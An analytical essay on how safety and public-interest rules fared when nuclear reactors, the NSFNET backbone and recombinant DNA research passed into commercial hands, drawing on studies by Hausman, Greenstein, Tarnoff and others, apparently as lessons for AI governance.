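Until the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities with a local monopoly. State regulators set prices that let the utilities recover their costs and earn a fair return. If a reactor broke down, the utility bought power elsewhere and could often pass the cost on to its customers. Several states then opened electricity generation to competition, and between about 1999 and 2007 the utilities transferred roughly half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some of these companies were independent buyers, and others were unregulated branches of the utility that had owned the reactor.

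Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the New York Times in 2000 that a buyer was clearly committed to nuclear power, but that it might also be "trying to make a quick buck".

The new owners certainly had more reason to keep reactors running. A nuclear plant's running costs were about 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.05 cents for a plant that burned fossil fuel. If the fossil plant sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns

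24 million kWh × (4.05 − 2.17) cents = about $450,000 a day

above its running costs, and loses that sum for every day it is shut. Four days of downtime cost more than the average site's liability premium for a year, now about $1.5 million.

Owners responded, as one would expect, by getting more electricity from their reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the reactors' output as a share of capacity rose by about 10 percentage points, mainly because outages became shorter. This added more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the rise in output. Part of the gain came from consolidation, since a company with many reactors can share its best people among them. Entergy, for example, flew a specialist and his equipment from one plant to another on the company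 jet to repair a generator.

Shorter outages could result from better management or from rushed maintenance. To find out which, the economist Catherine Hausman compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not, a method called difference-in-differences, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. The estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 0.1, not 0.4, because the other 0.3 also occurred at reactors that were not sold and so presumably had another cause. The method is valid only if safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales. Hausman argued that it would have, because state politics rather than the plants' safety records determined which reactors were sold.

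Nobody can observe the risk of a meltdown directly, so Hausman used five measures that plant operators would find hard to hide. "Initiating events" are unplanned shutdowns and other sudden changes in power. "Escalated enforcement" means formal action by the NRC over a serious breach of its rules. An earlier version, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives these estimates for 103 reactors.

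| Measure | Change after sale | Change after sale, for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Escalated enforcement | −35% | −42% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | −25% | −93% |
| Average exposure per worker | −18% | −69% |

The right-hand column adjusts for running time, since a reactor that runs for more of the year has more chances to go wrong. The middle column matters more to people who live near a plant, because they bear the total risk. None of the estimates in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimate for initiating events is compatible with anything from a fall of about 36 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent, and the range for fires runs from a fall of 77 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent. There are only about seven fires a year across all the reactors, so chance has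 a large effect on the figures. In the right-hand column, only the falls in initiating events and escalated enforcement are significant at the 5 per cent level.

Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the evidence on initiating events in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After correcting what they considered errors of method and data, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. It was clearly insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019), in the same issue of the journal.

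The claim that the sales made reactors safer depends on results from 2008 and 2009, which weakens it. But these were the last years in the data, and Hausman had found that the benefits grew with time as new owners learned, so the improvement may have been real but late. It would be hard to tell such an improvement from two lucky years. Still, the records do not show the large decline in safety that critics feared. Rose's study of airlines after deregulation came to a similar result, and in both industries the federal safety rules stayed in force throughout.

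### Millstone

The reactors that were later sold produced 70 per cent of their capacity between 1996 and 1998, compared with 82 per cent at reactors that were never sold. The difference was largely due to very long outages at a few plants, including Millstone in Connecticut.

Northeast Utilities, which operated the Millstone nuclear plant, expected competition to reach the electricity business and decided in the late 1980s to become a low-cost producer. *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, a history of the company by Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal, describes how managers held down spending at the plant while unfinished repairs piled up. George Galatis, an engineer, discovered that staff at Millstone's oldest reactor were breaching its licence during refuelling by moving all the hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than the rules allowed, which shortened the outage. He took his complaint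 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Time magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996.

By the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors were shut, and the NRC would not let them restart without a vote of its commissioners. One restarted in July 1998 and another in May 1999, but the oldest never ran again. Repairs and replacement power cost the company more than $1 billion, far more than it had saved.

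Anyone who believes that safety pays can cite Millstone, where cutting costs led to financial disaster. But the managers chose to cut costs anyway. The savings appeared in each year's accounts, while the losses came almost a decade later. The company lost the money without having an accident, because an employee complained and the NRC kept the plant closed. If neither had happened, cutting costs might have continued to look like good management.

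Millstone also complicates the later statistics. The data include only reactors still operating in 2000, so they omit the Millstone reactor that closed permanently. The other two were sold in 2001 and count as reactors that improved after their sale, but they were already recovering from the effects of an earlier attempt to prepare for competition. Hausman left out each plant in turn and found that no single one was responsible for the results. But enforcement actions had been rising across the sold reactors as a group before the sales, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal.

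Other plants besides Millstone also failed to find their own problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists followed ten plants from November 1996 to January 1998, when owners were cutting budgets. Workers, NRC inspectors and equipment failures revealed more than 200 problems. The plants' federally required internal auditors had found none of them.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the source of the unheeded warning in 1977, found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. At the hole, only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the reactor's pressure. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped as it did at Three Mile Island, but much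 faster.

The NRC had known since 2001 that reactors of this type could have cracked nozzles, and its staff had drafted an order that would have closed Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of that year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling outage planned for the end of March. The NRC and FirstEnergy compromised on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had heavily influenced the decision. The plant stayed shut for two years, at a cost of about $600 million. In 2006 the company admitted that its staff had misled the NRC about past inspections.

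INPO's inspectors had not found the hole either. The industry did learn from Davis-Besse, as it had from Three Mile Island, but only after corrosion had almost caused an accident. In 2003 INPO began special reviews of leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems.

Davis-Besse is the hardest case for the claim that reliable plants are safe plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* presents the industry's evidence that safety and reliability rise together. They often do, because a worn pump threatens both. But cleaning and inspecting a reactor's lid requires a shutdown, so postponing the work keeps the plant earning. The corrosion in Davis-Besse's lid set off no alarm, fire or emergency shutdown while it grew, and a plant in that condition would have scored well on most of Hausman's measures until someone inspected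 the lid.

### When the profit motive helps

In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman wrote that the mechanism relies heavily on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold if safety rules became less stringent. Because the NRC can close a plant, a hidden danger can cost the owner revenue. The owner of Millstone paid heavily when the NRC used that power, but the NRC hesitated at Davis-Besse, so the danger there cost the owner nothing for a few more months.

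The plant must also be very profitable to run. When the margin is $450,000 a day, an owner will spend a good deal to prevent a forced shutdown. If the margin falls to a tenth of that, the reward for preventing one falls in proportion. Hausman adds that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because there is little future income to protect. Both conditions weakened after the data ended in 2009. Cheap natural gas lowered electricity prices, and Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Vermont Yankee, both sold in the 2000s, closed in 2013 and 2014 because they were no longer profitable. Nobody has repeated the test on plants in that position.

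Hausman's last reservation is that the five measures leave out the most important risk, that of a catastrophe. They track small failures, on the assumption that a plant with fewer of those is also less likely to have a large one. Even if that is true, the owner would bear only part of the loss from a large failure. It would lose its reactor and pay its share of the retrospective premiums, but most of the damage outside the plant would fall on other owners, taxpayers or the victims. Anyone proposing to insure AI companies in the same way would have to decide how much of that damage the company at fault should pay for.

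## The internet: a public network handed to private carriers

American reactors changed owners under a regulator that could shut them down. When companies took over the internet between 1988 and 1995, no agency had that kind of power over them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) could set rules for NSFNET, the university backbone, because it helped fund the network. It never planned to fund it permanently, so much depended on which rules could remain in force after the funding ended.

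### Who paid for the backbone

In 1987 NSF chose a group led by Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster backbone. The group bid $14 million for five years, while rivals bid $25 million and $40 million, according to Technics History's *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*. It could bid so low because its partners, IBM and MCI, hoped to gain more than the fee. Merit's final report, *NSFNET*, explains that IBM wanted to learn about the technical standards that most campus networks used, and MCI wanted a reputation for carrying data as well as telephone calls. The backbone cost about $10 million in 1990. NSF paid less than $3 million of that and the state of Michigan paid $1 million, while IBM and MCI supplied the rest in services.

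Regional networks used the backbone for free, and Kahin reported that use was growing by 15 to 20 per cent a month or more. At that rate, traffic grows five- to ninefold in a year. NSF's Stephen Wolff suggested barring e-mail from the backbone so that private companies would carry it. This would have removed about 30 per cent of the traffic, but two months of growth would have replaced it.

Wolff did not want NSF to try to meet this demand indefinitely. He thought the government should help create a market for networks and then leave, because a public agency should not compete with viable businesses. Kesan and Shah (2001), in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, found little opposition to this plan in either party.

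### The research-only rule

NSF had a political reason for its acceptable use policy. It feared that Congress would cut its funding if taxpayers seemed to be subsidising industry (Tarnoff, 2016, *The Internet Should Be a Public Good*).

Wolff read the policy generously. From 1988 NSF let MCI's commercial e-mail service connect to the network, on the grounds that researchers could then write to more people. NSF judged traffic by its purpose rather than its sender, so the legal database Lexis could serve law students over the backbone but not Apple's legal department. According to Perlman (1995), in *Pricing the Internet*, NSF had no realistic way to check this and relied on users to police themselves.

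The small change of wording in June 1990 had a larger effect than its text suggests. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalled that providers stopped asking new customers what research or educational purpose they had. In 1992 Congress allowed any use that would tend to improve the network's ability to support research and education. This permitted nearly everything, because almost any paying customer helped to finance a bigger network. NSF and Congress had lawfully rewritten most of the rule before the backbone closed.

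While it lasted, the rule helped create the industry that replaced NSFNET. Companies afraid of breaking it bought connections from private networks instead, as NSF knew they would. Most of those private networks grew out of the non-profit regional ones. The founders of Performance Systems International (PSI), for instance, came from New York's regional network, which could not raise venture capital because it was a non-profit.

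### The contractor that sold access

In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to run the backbone for them. Wolff agreed in a letter that ANS could also connect commercial customers. The partners announced ANS a week later, but neither they nor NSF mentioned this permission. NSF released the agreement only after a competitor asked for it, about a year later.

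By then ANS had a for-profit subsidiary that sold access over the same cables that carried NSF's traffic, which no other company could do. William Schrader, the head of PSI, compared the arrangement to "taking a Federal park and giving it to K Mart". ANS replied that it contributed twice as much to the backbone as NSF did. The journalist Gordon Cook examined its tax documents and calculated that it contributed at most 4 per cent more than NSF and, on a stricter reading, was making a profit.

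In 1991 PSI and two other commercial networks built their own meeting point, the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX), where members swapped traffic without charging one another. ANS refused to join on those terms. It wanted to charge commercial customers more than their connections cost and put the surplus into a fund for the regional research networks. Telephone companies had long used a similar method to keep rural calls cheap. Perlman argues that ANS's surcharge could not survive competition, because customers could avoid it by using other networks.

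The quarrel threatened to split the internet. Dialog, which sold searches of its databases, bought access from ANS and found that it could reach only 25 per cent of the network, because ANS blocked commercial traffic to the regional networks that had not signed its agreement.

After a congressional hearing in March 1992, ANS agreed to connect to CIX for a trial period. NSF's inspector general later found that the agency had never recorded its reasons for favouring ANS or had the decision reviewed. The inspector general did not object to commercial use itself, which was consistent with NSF's mandate.

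### How NSF let go

NSF was more open about the next stage. In June 1992 it published a plan to replace the single backbone with several commercial ones, and received more than 200 pages of comments. Under the final version, four companies would run exchange points linking the new backbones, and the regional networks would buy their connections from commercial carriers. NSF shut down its backbone on 30 April 1995. The backbone had linked 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 by the time it closed.

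The plan gave carriers places to connect, but it neither required them to do so nor regulated what they could charge. Mitchell Kapor, who chaired CIX, had already suggested three ways to fill this gap in 1991. NSF could write a duty to connect into its contracts, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could impose one, or the carriers could sign binding agreements with each other. NSF adopted none of them. It also set no minimum performance standards for the exchange points, despite a warning from a NASA network manager, and they became congested.

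Kesan and Shah, who supported privatisation, blame the absence of a connection policy for much of the later lack of competition. Large carriers usually connected with each other for free and charged smaller ones. Small carriers had little bargaining power because they depended on the large ones far more than the reverse.

### Open standards

The internet's networks communicate through TCP/IP, a set of technical rules that anyone can use without permission or payment. Researchers developed it with Pentagon money in the 1970s. Living Internet, a history website, credits Dennis Jennings with choosing it for NSFNET in 1985, when several incompatible systems were in use. NSF then required it on the backbone.

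Carriers have kept this commitment to TCP/IP for more than thirty years since NSF left, though no regulator makes them do so. A carrier that switched to a private system in 1995 would have cut its customers off from the other 50,000 networks. By keeping the standard, companies gave up the chance to trap customers in systems of their own. IBM had to adapt its equipment because its university customers already used TCP/IP.

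Yet a shared standard only makes connection possible. Dialog, ANS and the regional networks all used TCP/IP, but Dialog still could not reach most of the network because the companies disagreed about money.

### Service to remote places

NSF's non-profit regional networks were supposed to serve every institution in a large area, however remote. Kahin saw in 1990 that commercial suppliers were cream-skimming, as the telephone business called it, by going after places cheap to connect, such as Boston, San Francisco and Washington, DC.

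Some invented figures show why competition for city customers threatened the regional networks. Suppose a network connects 20 city institutions at a cost of $5,000 a year each and five remote ones at $30,000 each. It covers the $250,000 total by charging each of its 25 members $10,000. A rival that serves only the city can charge $6,000 and still make a profit. If all the city members leave, each remote member has to pay $30,000 or lose its connection.

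Kahin suggested larger subsidies for networks with more miles of cable per member. At the 1992 hearing, recorded in *Management of NSF Network* (Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992), the regional networks' association also asked Congress to keep supporting remote communities. NSF instead phased out its support for the regional networks over four years. Tarnoff writes that for-profit companies soon bought the networks or drove them out of business.

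For a while, remote places did better than Kahin's warning implied. In a chapter also called *Commercialization of the Internet*, the economist Shane Greenstein (2001) found that the companies selling internet access in the 1990s covered nearly the whole country within a few years, which is rare for new infrastructure. A provider could start with little more than a server, a router and some modems, so even a small town could support one.

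Customers of these small providers dialled in over ordinary telephone lines, so the providers did not have to lay cables to them. More than 95 per cent of American households had a telephone, largely because a 1934 law had made universal service a national goal and regulators had kept rural prices low. As common carriers, the telephone companies had to serve everyone on equal terms, so they could not refuse calls to an internet provider. Mueller (2016) reports in *How Privatization and Competition Freed the Web and Made the Modern World* that Greenstein, in a later book, considers this regulation critical to the providers' rise. Older public rules had therefore taken over part of the regional networks' role.

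Dial-up was too slow for video and other heavy uses. Faster connections needed new or upgraded lines to each building, and remote places again became expensive to serve. By then Congress had begun to pay for some of this directly:

- **Schools and libraries.** The Telecommunications Act of 1996 led to a programme known as E-Rate, which covers between 20 and 90 per cent of the cost of their connections. Poorer and more rural schools get the larger discounts. Telecommunications companies pay for it through a levy that they usually pass on to customers.
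- **Rural areas.** The same levy supports carriers in places that are expensive to serve. In 2021 Congress added a separate programme of about $42 billion, mostly to build high-speed networks where there were none.

The regional networks' duty lapsed, and Congress later wrote a different version of it into law. The new version has lasted better, and the Supreme Court upheld the levy against a constitutional challenge in June 2025.

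### Equal treatment of traffic

Net neutrality is the principle that a company providing internet access should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some of it or charging for priority. NSF never promised this. Its own backbone excluded commercial traffic, and its plan for the commercial backbones did not cover how carriers should treat each other's data. Dial-up customers still had some protection because they could easily switch to another provider. Switching became harder when a cable or telephone company owned the only fast line into a home.

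The FCC tried to supply the missing rule, with the results shown below.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The FCC adopts neutrality principles as voluntary guidelines |
| 2015 | It adopts binding rules under President Obama |
| 2018 | It reverses them under President Trump |
| April 2024 | It restores them under President Biden |
| August 2024 | A federal appeals court suspends the restored rules |
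| January 2025 | The court strikes them down |

The dispute was over which of two categories in US communications law covered broadband. The FCC can regulate a "telecommunications service" as a common carrier, but it has much less power over an "information service", and Congress had not said clearly which one broadband was. For years judges accepted the FCC's answer, even when it changed, because a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference required them to respect an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in June 2024, as Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* explains. The appeals court then read the law for itself and held that broadband companies offer only an information service. Unless Congress acts, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit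 Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025).

Broadband companies welcomed the ruling and predicted more investment. The campaign group Public Knowledge called it a major setback for consumers and competition, but in August 2025 it and its allies decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. State laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* noted, so a customer's protection now depends on where they live. California's law, passed in 2018, is the best known.

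Net neutrality is a partial exception to the view that public rules decide what survives. A regulator backed it for most of a decade, but the regulator's power rested on a disputed reading of an old law, so each new president could reverse the policy. The nuclear safety committee has proved harder to remove because Congress named it in a statute.

### Security

Kahin's summary of the 1990 workshop ends with a security section that contains only a statement that the memo does not discuss security. Documents in that series often included such a line, so it is not proof of unusual carelessness. But it means that security, unlike the research-only rule, was never a commitment that companies could later break.

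The network's designers had built it for researchers who mostly trusted each other. Each network still announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, through the Border Gateway Protocol, and the neighbours have traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them. A network that makes a false announcement, by mistake or on purpose, can therefore draw in traffic meant for someone else. In 2019 the US standards agency described these hijacks as "one of the greatest current threats to today's Internet". Sherman (2020), in a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, found that many American companies could do more to prevent them and had not.

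Networks can now check routing announcements against signed records, but each operator decides whether to do so. Much of the benefit goes to other operators' customers, which makes poor routing security an externality. The protocol's weakness has also lasted, like TCP/IP's openness, because every network depends on the shared standard and nobody can replace it alone.

### Greenstein and Tarnoff

Greenstein and Tarnoff agree on most of the events but disagree about what the public gained and lost. Greenstein thinks privatisation worked because it let thousands of people experiment. Experiments were cheap, and most of the equipment already existed. Entrepreneurs adapted internet access to places and uses that nobody at NSF had predicted. Many failed, but the successes spread. Greenstein also thinks NSF was lucky, because the World Wide Web arrived just as the network opened to business and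 gave ordinary people a reason to want it.

Tarnoff argues that the US government built the network at great public expense and then "demanded nothing" in return for handing it to private carriers. He would have kept and expanded the non-profit regional networks, using fees from the commercial backbones, so that everyone had a right to cheap, fast access. He would also have had the FCC regulate the backbones as a public utility. Tarnoff admits that hardly anyone was asking for this in the early 1990s, when few people outside universities had heard of the internet.

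Greenstein's account better explains the speed of the internet's growth and the variety of its uses. By the late 1990s no more than 10 per cent of American households got their access from a university, and small local companies served about a quarter of household users. NSF struggled to supply even universities, so it probably could not have served households on this scale. But Greenstein was writing in 2001 about a market in which internet providers used telephone lines that the owners had to share.

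Tarnoff's account fits what came next. In *Ben Tarnoff on Building an Internet for the People*, he told Serpe that four companies held 76 per cent of American internet subscriptions. His account also explains why backbone companies can keep the terms of their connections secret, and why the FCC had to look for authority over broadband in a law that did not clearly provide it. He is right about connection terms, but "demanded nothing" is too strong overall, since NSF required TCP/IP and paid for public exchange points. NSF had the most bargaining power before 1995, when every carrier wanted to reach the universities on its network, and Kapor had already told it what to ask for. A duty to connect on fair terms need not have prevented the experiments that Greenstein admires, and it would probably have helped the small companies that ran many of them.

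Both accounts are compatible with the narrow lesson that what NSF built into a shared technical standard lasted, while the duties that depended on its funding lapsed when the funding stopped. The standard lasted because a carrier that abandoned it would have lost its connection to the other networks. Few safety measures have that advantage. For example, a carrier that never checks its neighbours' routing announcements stays connected, and its customers are unlikely to notice.

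## Genetic engineering: scientists' safety rules meet an industry

NSF let companies take over the internet without asking much of them. By contrast, the biologists who learned to move genes between species wrote detailed safety rules before anyone had a product to sell. But like NSF's research-only rule, these rules were a condition of government grants, which the companies that came later did not need.

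### From a pause to the guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting a gene out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides and can sometimes make the protein the gene encodes, such as human insulin.

Some of these scientists worried that they might turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. Many scientists were dismayed, but Berg (1995) recalled that everyone observed the pause.

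In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most experiments resume, with containment to match the estimated risk. They wanted scientists to keep deferring three kinds of work: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that made a harmful product. They expected to relax the precautions as knowledge improved, but warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems.

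The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected American research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, which Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 kept air flowing into the laboratory so that microbes could not drift out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, the strictest of which required bacteria so weakened that they were very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

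NIH could cut off a scientist's grant, or every recombinant DNA grant at a university, if someone broke its guidelines. The Asilomar agreement carried no such penalty. Fredrickson, NIH's director in 1976, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the agreement was already losing its hold on scientists by that spring. He therefore issued the guidelines before completing an environmental review, although opponents could sue over the omission and later did.

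### Companies outside the rules

The Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* stated in 1977 that the guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research. Genentech, the first company to build its business on recombinant DNA, had opened the year before. *Regulators almost killed biotech before it began* (Klee, 2025) notes that professors who invented the technology worked closely with Genentech. In July 1977 the trade journal Chemical & Engineering News reported that probably fewer than a dozen companies had research under way or definite plans for it. Eli Lilly hoped to make insulin, Upjohn wanted new antibiotics, and General Electric was interested in bacteria that could clean up oil spills. Every company the journal contacted said it was following the guidelines voluntarily.

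Congress's Office of Technology Assessment gave several reasons for this in 1981. If someone sued, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of proper care, so a company that ignored them risked losing. Companies also wanted to avoid a new law. Compliance was fairly cheap, because drug makers already took similar steps to prevent contamination of their products, and the debate had come early enough for them to design their laboratories around the rules.

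The threat of a law soon faded. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that companies formed after the period when a law seemed inevitable might take shortcuts.

The companies wanted changes to two parts of the rules:

- **Volume.** The guidelines extended the 10-litre limit to all recombinant cultures unless NIH was satisfied that the DNA was harmless. Abbott Laboratories' head of antibiotics research expected that commercially useful work would need more. From September 1979, NIH's advisory committee reviewed companies' requests for exceptions and recommended approval for the production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon, among other products. At first, companies had to describe their equipment. A year later they only had to name the containment level, and each company's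 own biosafety committee judged whether the factory met it.
- **Secrecy.** Telling the government about an unpatented invention could count as publishing it, which would destroy most foreign patent rights and leave only a year to apply in the United States. Lilly's vice president for research wanted biosafety committees made up entirely of employees, or a federal reviewer that could keep secrets. In January 1980, NIH added a procedure that let a company find out whether the government would have to release its records before formally submitting them. If so, the company got them back.

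In January 1977 the Commerce Department also encouraged compliance by offering to process patent applications up to six months faster for inventors who certified that they followed the guidelines. It allowed exceptions where full compliance would have meant losing trade secrets or patent rights.

In May 1979 NIH's advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH money, but Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, kept them voluntary. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called this "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee was giving companies its approval without any authority over them. The committee had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, more than a year after it began reviewing factory-scale proposals.

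By 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees with NIH. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies broke the rules, but this is only mildly reassuring because hardly anyone was checking. NIH could not punish a company, and its advisers visited factories only to gather information.

### Cities that made the rules law

Some local governments made the NIH guidelines mandatory themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions,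 and the council agreed in February 1977. Princeton, Berkeley and several other places also made the guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland.

Fredrickson feared that a patchwork of local rules would hold back the research, but in Greater Boston local rules seem to have helped. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation enabled the industry to operate. Boston also had Harvard and MIT, so its example doesn't prove that strict rules attract companies, but it does show that an industry can flourish under mandatory rules, including rules written by people with no stake in it.

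### Why the rules loosened

NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly. The dates below come mainly from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH lowers many containment levels, exempts the safest experiments and adds a procedure for further revisions |
| January 1980 | It relaxes the rules for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory bacterium in about 80% of studies |
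| November 1980 | It stops registering or reviewing about 97% of permitted experiments |
| July 1981 | It exempts most work with K-12 |
| April 1982 | It simplifies the guidelines but keeps them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

One explanation is that the feared hazards turned out to be small. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Researchers had tried to make it dangerous by giving it genes for known toxins, and had failed. Foreign DNA also tended to make bacteria less able to survive. Experts on infection already knew some of this, and Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines should have consulted more of them.

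Talbot reported in 1983 that laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. If every clone were an independent trial and any harm would have come to light, a million harmless clones would make a risk above about 3 in a million per clone unlikely, because

(1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ 5 per cent.

By the same test, 20 safe shuttle launches would rule out only a risk above about 14 per cent per launch. The biologists' confidence therefore had a much better basis than NASA's. But most of the experiments used K-12 under some containment, so they provide little evidence about the toxin genes and dangerous microbes that worried people most in 1975.

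The other explanation is that the prospect of profit changed what scientists wanted. Shortly after the 1976 guidelines came out, Stanford asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to review its policy on patenting recombinant DNA inventions, according to the agency's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). In August 1977 Fornell, who managed patents for the University of Minnesota, wrote to a government patent lawyer about the bills in Congress. He opposed Senator Edward Kennedy's plan for a separate safety commission, preferring an agency that would protect inventors' secrets, and asked to be told when "our lobbying bit" was needed.

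Patents became more valuable in 1980. In June, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that an inventor could patent a genetically engineered organism. In December, Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own and license inventions they had made with federal money, so a biologist could now hope to profit from publicly funded work.

Historians have generally given commerce more weight than the scientists did. Yi's *The Recombinant University* traces how market forces and legal changes reshaped biomedical researchers' "moral and scientific life". *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) points out that one early experiment both alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs, so the two motives developed together. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) follows what it calls the social transformation of the technology between 1972 and 1982.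 Wright argues that policy did not simply follow the facts, because much scientific uncertainty remained.

The timing favours the first explanation for the early changes, since the Falmouth workshop and the 1978 revision both came before the patent ruling. Some scientists also opposed regulation for their own reasons. James Watson, who had helped to discover DNA's structure, regretted supporting the pause and campaigned against any law from 1975, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. At a 1977 conference in the series that had first raised the alarm four years earlier, 137 of the 160 scientists present signed a letter saying that Congress was responding to exaggerated fears. In 1981, when the commercial boom was well under way, the NIH committee considered a proposal from Allan Campbell and the Asilomar organiser David Baltimore to make the guidelines voluntary and drop all penalties.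 The committee voted 17 to 3 the next February to keep them mandatory for grant holders.

Commercial pressure explains how NIH treated companies better than the harmlessness of K-12 does. That harmlessness was a reason to require less containment, but it had no bearing on whether a company should be able to withhold information or judge its own factory. NIH was also poorly placed to resist commercial pressure. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, it had a mission to promote the work it oversaw, and its director said publicly in 1980 that NIH must avoid becoming a regulator.

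### What survived and what Asilomar left out

The practice of matching containment to risk survived, as did the local committees that reviewed experiments. After 1978, each committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. These protections delayed some drug companies, which had to build better laboratories first, and gave two European groups about a year's head start on copying hepatitis B genes, which the American rules prohibited at the time. The people at Asilomar had expected the rules to be rewritten, and most of the detailed restrictions were removed lawfully, with public notice and a vote.

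The guidelines lasted longer than NSF's research-only rule largely because NIH went on paying for research, so a university that ignored them risked its grants. Companies had no such reason to comply, although older laws covered what they sold. The Food and Drug Administration required a full application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even one identical to an approved drug. This meant a regulator with legal powers protected patients, but people living near a factory depended mostly on its owner's judgement.

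The Asilomar meeting dealt with laboratory accidents. It did not try to settle who should own the technology, how companies should behave or whether governments would use it for weapons. In June 1982, NIH's committee decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop weapons, reasoning that the international convention of 1972 already covered such work. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was running a large secret weapons programme.

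### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers deliberately invited younger researchers. One person interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) had come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones with a say. He doubted that a meeting like the first could happen again, because the tools had become cheap and widely available.

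Hurlbut (2025) went further in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. In Hurlbut's view, this idea protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually breeds distrust. The Cambridge review board fits this criticism, since residents there wanted to decide for themselves whether the scientists' rules were good enough.

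The agenda of the 2025 Asilomar meeting included AI, biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, warned that hostile groups could turn new biotechnologies into weapons and that AI could speed this up. The meeting produced no joint declaration, which Bossu (2025) complained about in *La conférence d’Asilomar 2025, un miroir aux alouettes*. It instead published "entreaties", each supported by at least 10 per cent of attendees. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* lists the combination of AI with synthetic biology among their subjects.

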